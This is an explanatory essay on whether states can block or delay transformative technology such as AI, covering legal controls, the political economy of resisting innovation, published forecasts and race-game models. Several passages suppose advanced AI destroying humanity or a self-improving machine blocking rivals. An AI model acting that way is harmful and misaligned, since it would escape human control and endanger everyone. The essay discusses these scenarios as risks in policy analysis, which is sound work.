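# Government Control of Transformative Technology: Will States Block Rapid Technological Advance?

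## What does the claim say, and what would count as blocking a technology?

Governments can control a new technology by forbidding its development, requiring a licence to sell or export it, keeping the knowledge behind it secret, or taking it over for their own use. States have used such powers on nuclear physics, cryptography, satellites, computer chips and some kinds of biology. In 2026 the United States extended them to artificial intelligence (AI). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one of these measures, a request that companies let the government examine new models before release.

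Some people predict that, because of these powers, governments will suppress a transformative technology or slow it to a tolerable pace before it can change the world quickly. A transformative technology is one that could change the economy, military power or daily life as much as electricity or nuclear weapons did. People usually raise this prediction as an objection to forecasts of very rapid change.

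Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for forecasting accelerating progress in computing, replied to his critics in a chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which the web page *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints in part. One of the thirteen criticisms he summarised there was "the likelihood of government regulation", the view that regulation "will slow down and stop the acceleration of technology". He replied that only a worldwide totalitarian state could do that. He also quoted Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, who told a conference in 2002 that most Americans would not sit still while an elite uploaded their minds into computers.

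People who want faster progress also worry that governments might block it. The blog Fight Aging! (2005), in *Regulation, Government, "The Singularity is Near"*, disputed Kurzweil's confidence and called the freedom to do research something "we must fight for".

Later writers also raised the objection. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that machines more intelligent than people would design still more intelligent ones, "absent defeaters". His defeaters included active prevention by legal, financial or military means. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), researchers at the institute Epoch AI, put regulation first among the counterarguments they examined in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind listed "deliberate slowdown" as one of seven possible bottlenecks between human-level AI and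 AI that outperforms large organisations of people.

### Four outcomes under one word

Suppose a small company has an idea for a pill that lets people safely go without sleep for a week. If every country forbids the research and nobody ever makes the pill, that is prevention. If regulators demand ten more years of trials and the pill reaches pharmacies in 2045 instead of 2035, that is delay. Under restricted access, the pill exists, but only licensed hospitals may stock it and the recipe stays secret. In a state takeover, the government acquires or directs the technology instead of stopping it, for example if the army buys the company and gives the pills to its pilots.

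Prevention, delay, restricted access and government takeover might all be called "blocking", but they have very different implications for a forecast of rapid change. Prevention makes the forecast wrong, while delay pushes back its date. Under restricted access, a few permitted users may still change the world with the technology while the public sees no sign of it. A takeover could even bring the technology sooner, if the government spends more on it than the company could.

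A government could also block some companies without blocking the technology. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) discusses what could happen once AI systems do the work of AI research, and warns that badly designed controls could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. The technology would still advance at the favoured company.

Delay is probably the hardest of these to establish, because it requires estimating when the technology would have arrived had the state done nothing. Many inventions go unused for reasons that have nothing to do with government, such as high cost or low demand.

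How long a delay must last to count as blocking a technology depends on the forecast. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each step after it, and he gave Kurzweil's date for human-level AI as 2030. A worldwide ban on AI research from 2025 to 2045 would therefore have made Kurzweil's date wrong without contradicting Chalmers's conclusion. Erdil and Besiroglu instead used economic output, defining explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its previous annual peak. To block that, regulation would have to hold growth near its historical rates for several decades, so a five-year pause would be far too short.

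### Stopping invention and stopping use

A state can restrict how a technology is made or how people use it. Erdil and Besiroglu gave examples of both for AI. A government could restrict large training runs (the long computations in which a model learns from data) or make them more expensive, much as governments now restrict nuclear power. It could instead allow training but bar AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless a person supervises it. Erdil and Besiroglu also considered a strict reading of copyright law, which would limit the data developers may train on and so reduce their incentive to invest.

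Whether a ban on use counts as a block depends on the forecast in question. Chalmers concludes that machines far more intelligent than people will exist, and a ban on using them in courtrooms would not make that false. Forecasts of explosive growth are about output, and enough bans on use could make them wrong even if a very capable machine existed, since each task that the law reserves for people can delay the tasks connected to it.

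Rules are also easier to enforce on a hospital, which has an address, a licence and something to lose, than on research, which can move elsewhere or continue in secret. The largest AI training runs, however, need so much hardware that they are hard to hide.

The distinction between use and invention mostly disappears when an AI system does AI research, because using the system is a way of inventing the next one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends more oversight of data centres that do this work, and ways to pause particular research jobs. Such rules would govern both use and invention.

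### The legal instruments and some terms

Four legal instruments recur in the history of technology control. They regulate disclosure, publication or movement across borders, and none of them forbids invention.

Classification is the legal marking of information as secret, with penalties for disclosing it. The general American rules are in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order sets three levels, according to the harm that disclosure could do to national security: "confidential" for damage, "secret" for serious damage and "top secret" for exceptionally grave damage. It covers only information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Basic scientific research is exempt unless it clearly relates to national security. A private inventor with no government ties is therefore mostly outside this system, though a separate, broader law covers nuclear weapons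 information.

A US secrecy order closes part of that gap. It forbids an inventor from disclosing the contents of a patent application and stops the patent from being granted.

An export control requires a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners. Many of these controls cover dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples.

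Prior restraint is a government order that forbids publication before it happens. US courts rarely allow it. Punishing someone after publication is a separate matter, and by then the information is public.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as better ones appear. That makes the term awkward to write into law. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the 2026 order on pre-release review of "covered frontier models" left the definition of that term to a later process. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, are publicly available.

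### Five conditions

The claim is that governments will try to block rapid technological advance and that they will succeed. For both predictions to come true, a state must have the means to block a technology and a motive to use them. It must also act in time, rival states must not undo its controls, and the controls must last.

Means includes both the legal authority to stop an activity and the practical ability to find and stop it. A state can have one without the other. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that rules on AI training should be enforceable for some time for runs above roughly 10^27 arithmetic operations, because such runs need so much equipment. If a few machines in a basement could produce the same result, officials could have the same legal authority but would not know where to look.

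A government with the power to block a technology may still choose not to. Genewein and colleagues list things that might lead governments to favor a slowdown: accidents, use by rogue actors, military or political abuse, and public backlash. But when Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first.

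Timing matters because some steps are hard to reverse. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asked whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. He argued that the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could make restraint impossible, and he doubted that anyone would recognise the point of no return when it came. Open-weight models are hard to restrain once released, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put such models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, a government that waits to see what a closed model can do has perhaps a few months before a similar model is free to download.

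Even if a state perfectly enforces its rules against a technology at home, the technology can still arrive from abroad. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that rules to slow AI would probably need international agreement, because otherwise they could favour whichever countries ignored them. Genewein and colleagues describe a related problem, in which development moves to places with weaker oversight.

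The last condition is durability. Chalmers thought active prevention entirely possible but found it "not obvious" that it could succeed indefinitely. Improving algorithms are one reason it might not. By the estimate that Genewein and colleagues use, they cut the computation needed for a given level of AI performance to about a third each year. If that continued for five years, a system that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24, and a legal threshold fixed at today's figure would no longer cover it. The government could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller computers, which Erdil and Besiroglu expected to require increasingly pervasive surveillance.

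How strictly the conditions must hold depends on the outcome. Preventing a technology requires all of them to hold everywhere and permanently. Delaying it by ten years requires them to hold for ten years, and rivals do not have to cooperate as long as they are slow. A state takeover hardly requires rivals to hold back at all, and competition with them may be why the state takes over.

Both sides of the argument appeal to precedent. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) even argues that prominent disputes about AI's future are best understood as disagreements over the history and future of technological change, more than over the technology itself. But a precedent usually bears on only one or two of the conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu take an example from the historian David Jeremy. During the Industrial Revolution, England tried to keep its lead by forbidding skilled workers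 to emigrate and manufacturers to export certain machines. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway between the 1780s and the 1840s, and the government eventually gave up the bans. It had the motive and the legal authority, but enforcement at the border failed while foreigners badly wanted the goods. This case doesn't show whether a state could control a technology that needs an enormous and visible plant, or whether it would want to.

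The same caution applies to successes. When an inventor obeys a secrecy order, that is good evidence that the government has legal power over the inventor, but it is no evidence that the government could stop a laboratory in another country from pursuing the same idea.

Multiplying separate estimates for the five conditions also wouldn't give a reliable probability that all of them hold, because the conditions are not independent. A visible disaster could give every major government the same motive at once and reduce their rivalry, while a rival's lead could remove that motive entirely. If each condition had a four in five chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to four in five, depending on how the conditions are related.

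## Why do some people expect states to block rapid advance?

A technology can make a country richer and still cause its rulers to lose power. People who expect states to block rapid advance often start from this threat, since the rulers who face it also make the law. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) presents a formal theory of how this threat led some nineteenth-century governments to obstruct railways and factories that would have given them more income to tax.

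### Rulers who fear replacement

Some people expect states to block rapid advance because of the political replacement effect, in which rulers block a useful innovation when it makes them more likely to lose power. Innovation may enrich a rival group, as industry enriched factory owners. It may also cause unrest in places where the ruler has few troops, because the troops are stationed where unrest used to start. Offering the ruler a share of the gains doesn't help, since nobody can credibly promise to keep paying a ruler who has lost power.

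Suppose a ruler draws revenue of 10 and has a 0.9 chance of surviving in office. A new industry would raise revenue to 14 but cut the chance of survival to 0.6. Expected revenue is 0.9 × 10 = 9 from blocking and 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 from adopting, so the ruler blocks. The ruler would adopt only if the chance of survival afterwards were above 9/14, or about 0.64. Now suppose a foreign army threatens to invade, and without the new industry the ruler's chance of survival falls to 0.5. With the industry it stays at 0.6, because the factories can also make weapons. Expected revenue from blocking is now only 5, compared with 8.4 from adopting, so the ruler adopts.

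This example takes the chances of survival as given. Acemoglu and Robinson derive them from the choices of citizens, who replace a ruler when a challenger would leave them better off, even after the cost of the change. In their model, innovation multiplies output by α. A ruler who innovates has an advantage of μ over challengers, and a ruler who leaves things alone has an advantage γ times as large. The ruler who adopts survives with probability ½ + μ. The ruler who blocks survives with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1), where the last term reflects the appeal of a challenger who would bring the innovation in. Neither probability can go below 0 or above 1. The ruler adopts if

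α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

For illustration, the table assumes a 10% gain in output (α = 1.1) and an advantage three times as large without innovation (γ = 3). It sets current revenue to 1.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Survival if adopting | Survival if blocking | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.00 | Blocks |
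| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

A ruler with no advantage adopts new technology because citizens would otherwise turn to someone who will. A very secure ruler also adopts it, because the disruption poses no threat. A ruler between these two blocks it, because their position is safe only as long as nothing changes.

Acemoglu and Robinson then add income that rulers receive from holding office and that does not grow with technology, such as feudal dues. The more of this income a ruler has to lose, the more attractive blocking becomes. An educated workforce makes blocking less attractive because it raises the gains from industry. So does a foreign threat, because a backward country is easier to invade.

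They use the theory to explain why industry spread so unevenly. The landed aristocracies of Britain and, later, Germany were secure enough to tolerate it. The less secure rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary opposed even railways. On an index that sets Britain in 1900 at 100, industrial output per person rose from 8 to 85 in Germany between 1800 and 1913, but only from 6 to 20 in Russia. Russia's rulers changed course after losing the Crimean War. Industrialisation then brought the urban unrest they had feared, and a revolution broke out in 1905.

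Acemoglu and Robinson call such interpretations "necessarily speculative". Nobody measured how secure each ruler was, so one can easily conclude afterwards that a ruler who blocked technological advance must have been moderately secure.

The theory also gives less support than it first seems to for the prediction that states will block transformative technology. In the basic model, a ruler with any advantage has at least an even chance of staying in power after adopting an innovation. An innovation that doubles output is therefore always worth adopting, since adopting it is worth at least 2 × ½ = 1 and blocking it is worth at most 1. A ruler would block such a large innovation only if adopting it pushed the chance of staying in power well below a half, or if office brought a large income that the innovation did not increase. The leaders of the United States and China also each face a powerful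 foreign rival, which according to the theory should make them more willing to adopt.

Someone who expects states to block advanced AI could argue that it might threaten rulers far more than railways did, because it could shift both economic and military power. Acemoglu later suggested a parallel between the uneven spread of industry in the nineteenth century and decisions about AI today.

### Losers who turn to politics

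Even rulers who feel safe may block a technology to please people who would lose money from it. In *Monopoly Rights* (1999), the economists Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott modelled industries in which a group of workers or other suppliers keeps better methods out by controlling the inputs to an existing process. They found that ending such arrangements could roughly triple a poor country's output without additional inputs.

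Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that groups block new technology mainly to protect their income. They argue that a group strong enough to block a technology should be strong enough to allow it and take some of the gains. Britain's landowners supported industrialisation, although it hurt land values, because they kept their political power. This is a good objection where the losers run the government, but it is weaker where they control only a guild or a licensing board, because such a body can refuse permission without being able to tax the winners.

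The economic historian Joel Mokyr pointed out in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (1996) that a market gives people no way to vote against a technology. They can refuse to buy a new product, but they cannot stop others from buying it. Those who expect to lose from a technology therefore try to move the decision to a court, a parliament or a regulator. The winners could in principle compensate them, but it is hard to identify the losers and measure their losses. Consumers may also support moving the decision, because they don't trust sellers to tell them whether something new is safe.

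*Technological Inertia in Economic History* (Mokyr, 1992) describes two cases of resistance to new technology. An English law of 1551 banned the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth. The authorities enforced the ban until the last decades of the eighteenth century, and Parliament repealed it only in 1809. In Germany, where the car was invented, blacksmiths, horse breeders and railway investors formed a coalition to slow its spread. By 1914 Germans owned far fewer cars than the French or the British.

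Other groups failed to block new technology. Scribes' guilds resisted the printing press in the 1460s, but not for long, because its benefits were so large. British handloom weavers rioted against the power loom in the 1820s without slowing its adoption. Mokyr thought Britain led the Industrial Revolution because its government consistently sided with innovators against those who resisted. A motive to resist is therefore not enough to predict a block, because officials also have to side with the people who stand to lose.

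Mokyr nevertheless expected the opponents of innovation to win eventually in any country left to itself. This is Cardwell's law, named after the British historian Donald Cardwell. SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell's Law* (2012) defines it as the rule that a society on its own is technologically creative only for short periods. In *Cardwell's Law and the Political Economy of Technological Progress*, Mokyr (1994) simulated the struggle between innovators and their opponents as a random process in which institutions adapt. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy ended in permanent stagnation.

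When Mokyr simulated several competing economies, Cardwell's law no longer held for the world as a whole, even if it held for each economy separately. Competition between states is thus the main exception to the law. The law also does not predict when stagnation will begin, so a forecast of rapid change within ten or twenty years could come true before stagnation began.

### Rules that accumulate

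A technology may also stall without anyone deciding to stop it. J. Storrs Hall, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued this in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). Hall asked why the cheap nuclear energy and private flying machines that people expected in the 1960s never came. American energy use per person had grown for generations and then levelled off in the 1970s. Hall put much of the blame on regulation, lawsuits and centralised research funding. He argued that regulation made nuclear plants ever more expensive and that liability suits crippled the makers of small aircraft.

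Rules accumulate because officials have more reason to add them than to remove them. People blame regulators for plane crashes but rarely for planes that were never built. Suppose a new product needs twenty approvals and has a 95% chance of getting each. If the decisions are independent, it has a 36% chance of getting all twenty (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). With forty approvals, the chance falls to 13%.

The real odds are better than that, since applicants can usually change a design and try again. Hall's examples also have other explanations. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which gave Americans a reason to use less energy regardless of regulation. Congress limited lawsuits over older small aircraft in 1994, but production recovered to only a fraction of its 1970s peak, so liability was probably not the whole problem.

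Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied a similar argument to AI in March 2023 (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen*, Fortune). He argued that technology lowers prices and raises quality every year in lightly regulated industries such as software and televisions. In education, health care and housing, he wrote, innovation is "virtually forbidden" and prices keep rising. The regulated industries therefore take a growing share of spending, which he expected to approach 99%.

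Suppose, for example, that people spend equal amounts on regulated industries and other industries, and keep buying the same quantities. If prices in the regulated industries rise 4% a year and prices in the others fall 4% a year, the regulated industries will take about 92% of spending after thirty years. In practice, people buy more of what gets cheaper, which slows the shift.

Andreessen concluded that AI could not cause mass unemployment because it was "already illegal across most of the economy". According to the Maltese business site BusinessNow.mt, he thought the usual economic arguments against such unemployment were unnecessary because the law would restrict AI first.

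But prices can rise in an industry without any ban on innovation. When productivity grows in factories, wages rise elsewhere too, because other employers have to compete for workers. A service that still needs as many hours of work as before then costs more. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it would make teaching and nursing more expensive even without regulation. "Illegal" is also too strong. The law often requires a licensed person to make or sign a decision, but that person may be free to use AI in reaching it. Laws that do bar AI from a job don't restrict AI research.

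By October 2025 Andreessen was predicting that AI would make the price of business services "collapse" and many expensive things "cheap or free" (Fortune, 2025). This doesn't strictly contradict his earlier prediction, since business services are less regulated than hospitals, but it leaves much less room for a legal barrier across most of the economy.

### Regulators who copy one another

An inventor obstructed by one country's rules can try another country. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued on his blog Overcoming Bias that this option is disappearing. He thinks officials and experts around the world increasingly form a single community whose members want one another's respect, so they tend to adopt similar policies even though no treaty or world government makes them. His examples include nuclear power and the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments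 with little else in common imposed similar restrictions within weeks.

If Hanson is right, Mokyr's exception to Cardwell's law may no longer apply. Innovation survived in the simulation because several economies competed. If regulators everywhere make the same decision, the world is in effect a single economy and may stagnate as a single economy would. This is perhaps the most pessimistic form of the argument, because it doesn't require a ruler who fears losing power or a lobby that is strong in every country.

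But regulators still differ on important matters. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while China was building about twenty. Sweden kept its primary schools open in the spring of 2020 when most of Europe closed them. One large country that permits a technology may be enough for it to advance, and countries are more tempted to permit what others prohibit when more money or military strength is at stake. Regulators who copy each other can also spread permission as easily as prohibition. If officials admire a country that adopted a technology early, the same wish for respect would lead them to follow it.

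### Two forecasts from 2023

Some forecasters have estimated the chance that people will deliberately hold AI back. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the other steps going well. These included a 70% chance that human regulation would not derail the technology and a 90% chance that early AGIs would not cause a delay themselves, for example by warning people to slow down.

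They therefore gave deliberate human obstruction a 30% chance. They expected pressure to regulate to grow greatly as AGI approached, because people would see computers that could think and talk and would fear for their jobs. Governments would also see the consequences for national security. They listed biological weapons, nuclear power, human cloning and the editing of heritable human genes as precedents. They still thought obstruction less likely than not, because AI could do so much for the economy and people's lives. They described the figures as guesses.

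The 30% is a forecast that regulation will delay AGI past 2043, so rules that moved it from 2042 to 2045 would count. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that even a relatively small delay could be decisive with so little time until 2043. Regulation is also only a small part of why their overall estimate is so low. If they had been certain that people would not obstruct AGI, the estimate would have been 0.57% instead of 0.40%. Their lowest probability for any step, 16%, was for making AGI cheap enough to run.

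Erdil and Besiroglu set a much higher bar, since regulation would have to prevent explosive growth for decades. They judged this "unlikely", which on their scale means a 10% to 33% probability. They mainly compared AI with nuclear technology. Governments have restricted nuclear power fairly effectively, but arms control has not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading, because the military advantage is so great. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the incentives to adopt AI were closer to those for nuclear weapons, so they expected governments to coordinate imperfectly.

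Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that control over hardware would last, partly because the human brain shows that human-level intelligence needs no more energy or data than one person uses. But they thought that large, visible AI failures might frighten people into action. They admitted there were few precedents, because hardly any past technology could have raised output tenfold, so their conclusion is based more on a judgement about incentives than on past cases.

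They also noted that the value of AI affects both the case for regulation and the resistance to it. If AI is less valuable than they expected, governments will find it easier to restrict, but there will be less growth to block. If it is extremely valuable, a ban would matter far more, and governments would have a much stronger reason to avoid one.

Some of the conditions that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described have arrived since both forecasts were published in 2023. Talking computers are now ordinary, and their effect on jobs is a political issue. Governments have responded with measures narrower than a ban on development. The European Union's 2024 AI Act prohibits a few uses and regulates others, and in 2026 the United States asked companies to let it examine new models before release. Neither has stopped companies from training frontier models. World output is still growing far more slowly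 than 30% a year, so no government has yet had to decide whether to give up the kind of growth that Erdil and Besiroglu studied. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's deadline is sixteen years away.

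## Why do others say that no state can stop it?

A government that bans a technology gives every other government a chance to get it first. The computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made this argument in *Technological Singularity* (1993). The singularity was his name for the moment when technology produces minds more intelligent than people, after which progress would escape human control. Vinge wrote that work towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it". He argued that advances in automation bring such economic or military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

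### Many rivals and many routes

Vinge could imagine the singularity failing to happen, but only for technical reasons. For instance, if a single brain cell does far more computing than most researchers believed, computers might stop improving long before they matched a brain.

A ban would also have to cover several kinds of research. Vinge named four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. Developers of better networks and interfaces mostly did not think they were working towards superhuman intelligence. A regulator would struggle to license a project whose own staff do not know where it is leading. But some routes may be much slower than others, so a ban on the fastest one could still cause a long delay.

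Vinge's argument is mainly about whether states can prevent a technology. The "someone else" who gets it first may be a foreign army that keeps it secret, in which case a state would control the technology and restrict access to it. Vinge also thought people could influence how the singularity began, because "we are the initiators".

### Progress under regulation

Kurzweil's claim that only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop progress relied more on the historical record. Fight Aging! quotes his observation that technology had grown exponentially with "extensive regulation in place". Fisher and Severini explain that, in his view, each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but the next builds on it, so technology as a whole keeps advancing.

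This makes the trend hard to stop, since a state that blocks one technology leaves the others free to advance. It also makes the trend a poor guide to any particular technology. Total computing power could keep growing exponentially for decades even if states successfully banned one use of it.

The record also shows only that past regulation did not stop progress. Kurzweil's main example is computing, which Andreessen described as lightly regulated. Computing may have improved so quickly partly because it was lightly regulated, and if so, its history is weak evidence about what would happen under strict rules.

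Fight Aging! compared Kurzweil's picture of research to gel in a packet, which flows to another country when one country squeezes it. The blog doubted that the world has a fixed amount of freedom to do research. If all the large countries tightened their rules at once, research restricted in one could not simply move to another of them.

Exponential progress may also require more and more research effort. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, keeping the same pace of progress would take eight times as much effort after 39 years. Unless machines supply the extra effort, progress will depend increasingly on large budgets, which governments can cut or redirect.

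The computer scientist Bill Hibbard complained in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005) that Kurzweil asked whether regulation would slow technology but not whether governments should regulate AI. Hibbard pointed out that Kurzweil had just co-written a newspaper article opposing publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Kurzweil evidently thought that restricting access to some knowledge was possible and wise.

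### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a more general version of the argument in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

Bostrom argues that neglecting a technology only postpones it. Researchers may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Suppose a forbidden project would cost $10 billion today and the cost halves every five years. After fifty years it would cost about $10 million, which a small company or a rich individual could pay. A ban would then have to restrain thousands of people rather than a few governments.

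Bostrom gave two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to achieve, or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continues. A permanent, worldwide ban would be an example of the second. The conjecture cannot be used to prove that such a ban is impossible, because anyone who accepts it has already assumed that no such ban will last.

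The conjecture also includes no dates. It would be consistent with a ban that held for two hundred years, or with a capability that people obtained and never used. Someone who forecasts rapid change in the next twenty years needs a separate argument about timing.

### Europe's rival states

Some historians think rivalry between states has protected innovation before. Walter Scheidel, a historian of ancient Rome, told Stanford News (2019) that empires kept the peace but tended to stifle experimentation and dissent. After Rome fell, no single power ruled Europe again, and competition among its many states encouraged innovation. Eric Jones called this arrangement "the states system" in *The European miracle*.

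Rivalry within the system could give rulers a reason to attract inventors and adopt their inventions, and it could also make ideas harder to suppress. Scheidel emphasised the second effect. In a passage that the Schumacher Center for a New Economics quotes, he wrote that the system kept conservative forces from "consistently coordinating resistance" to new ideas.

In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Mokyr described how authors used these divisions. People smuggled Galileo's banned books out of Italy, and printers in Strasbourg and Leiden published them in the 1630s. Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam printed "Hamburg" on a title page to mislead the censors.

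Censorship still did great damage where a government or church could enforce it. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) estimated in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* that it reduced the average scholar's publications in Italy by 43%. Galileo spent his last years under house arrest. The authorities could punish an author and weaken learning in their own territory, but they could not keep his books out of the rest of Europe.

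Rivalry between states protects an idea more when more states could take it up. Edward Gibbon, the eighteenth-century historian of Rome, counted twelve kingdoms and three republics in Europe, besides many smaller states. If each of those fifteen had a 90% chance of banning an idea and decided independently, all of them would ban it only about one time in five (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21). With the same odds, if only two states could develop a technology, the chance that both would ban it would be 81%. Few states can build the most advanced computer chips, while almost any could print a book. States also may not decide independently, if Hanson is right that regulators copy one another.

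Political division alone was also not enough to produce an industrial revolution. Mokyr noted that India, the Middle East and Africa were fragmented for long periods without having one. Europe had a shared market for ideas as well, because its scholars wrote in Latin, travelled widely and exchanged letters and books across borders. Rival states that kept their discoveries secret from one another would be divided as Europe was, but would lack this exchange of ideas.

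Mokyr wrote that conservative forces might have won if wars or political accidents had gone differently. But he thought progress may be irresistible once under way, and that the world is not much closer to unification than it was in 1600.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to advance a technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. A state that advances alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If both advance, neither gains a lead and each gets 1. The last column of the table subtracts 2 from each state's payoff if either advances, as might happen with a technology that endangers everyone.

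| What the states do | Payoffs to A and B | Payoffs with a shared loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A advances, B holds back | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| A holds back, B advances | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| Both advance | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without the shared loss, each state does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives the nuclear arms race as an example.

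The governments Vinge describes, however, are in deadly fear, which changes the payoffs. With the shared loss, a state that breaks a mutual restraint gets 2 instead of 3, so neither has a reason to break it. But racing is also stable, because a state whose rival advances gets −1 by advancing and −2 by holding back.

The best choice now depends on what each state expects the other to do. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back, and L the size of the shared loss. Holding back is worth 3q − L(1 − q) on average, and advancing is worth 1 + 3q − L. Holding back is better if

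q > 1/L.

With a loss of 2, a state must be more than 50% sure that its rival will hold back. With a loss of 10, it needs to be only 10% sure. If the loss is 1 or less, no amount of trust is enough.

Both states must also recognise the danger. If A expects a loss of 10 but B expects a loss of only 0.5, B will advance, and A will advance too if it knows what B believes. The rivalry argument therefore depends on what states believe about the danger and about each other. The cadets and staff whom Chalmers met at West Point expected a foreign power to go ahead. Someone certain of that will favour advancing in this game, however large the shared loss.

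In the game, states choose once and at the same time, but real states can watch each other, make their restraint conditional and change course, which could give them more reason to trust a rival.

### When a race is worth running

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, used similar games in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In one of them, a player uses 1 point to build advanced AI, and a player who builds alone takes 10 points from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that the AI instead destroys everything and each player loses 10. Building alone is then worth −1 on average, compared with 0 if nobody builds. If both build, each gets −6 on average, while a player who holds back as the other builds gets −10. Each player therefore does best by doing whatever the other does.

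With the same payoffs, if the chance of destruction is below 45%, a player gains by building even if the other holds back. Above 90%, a player does better to hold back even if the other builds. Between those figures, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

Grace reported that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%, far below 45%. That seems to support Vinge. But Grace made up the payoffs, and in her game extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 instead of 10, mutual restraint would become stable at about 8%. The 90% figure would not change, because a player whose rival builds faces the same risk of extinction either way. A worse catastrophe can therefore make mutual restraint stable, but it gives no one a reason to leave a race that has already begun.

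In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace warned against treating what AI developers do as evidence of what is in their interests. She compared them to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are hurrying is not a good reason to bring a horse in.

Grace also doubted that restraint needs a world government or even a treaty. If AI were clearly dangerous to whoever built it, good information might be enough to stop most people from building it, just as almost nobody eats sand because almost everybody knows it would do them no good. Stigma or similar local laws could discourage others. These deterrents work less well while the danger is uncertain and the rewards are visible.

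She thought the economic forces behind technology were weaker than people suppose. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution, including nuclear energy and human cloning. Other advances went undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Penicillin eventually arrived, so the case is evidence for delay. It also differs from AI, because few people in 1928 knew what the mould was worth, while governments and investors already know that AI is valuable.

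Grace's most useful reply was to criticise the habit of thinking that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". Vinge and Bostrom gave reasons to doubt that a ban could last forever, but these do not rule out a long delay.

### Inevitability as a view of history

Chalmers took human choice more seriously than Vinge did. He thought active prevention, or a lack of will among people or machines, was more likely to stop an intelligence explosion than a natural limit on intelligence. But he thought it far from obvious that anything would stop it.

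He also considered the reply that a single superhuman machine determined to build better ones would make the explosion inevitable. That may be right for the first such machine, but if others already exist, they might be able to control it. The winner of a race could therefore block everyone else, and Vinge's argument does not rule this out.

Fisher and Severini question whether anyone can know that radical technological change is inevitable. They note that Vinge had already called the singularity inevitable in 1983, ten years before he added competition as a reason. They argue that anyone this confident must assume that machines can be intelligent, that the long-term pattern of history will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They regard these as philosophical views that science cannot settle. Bostrom's position is easier to defend because he treated radical change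 as likely but not certain.

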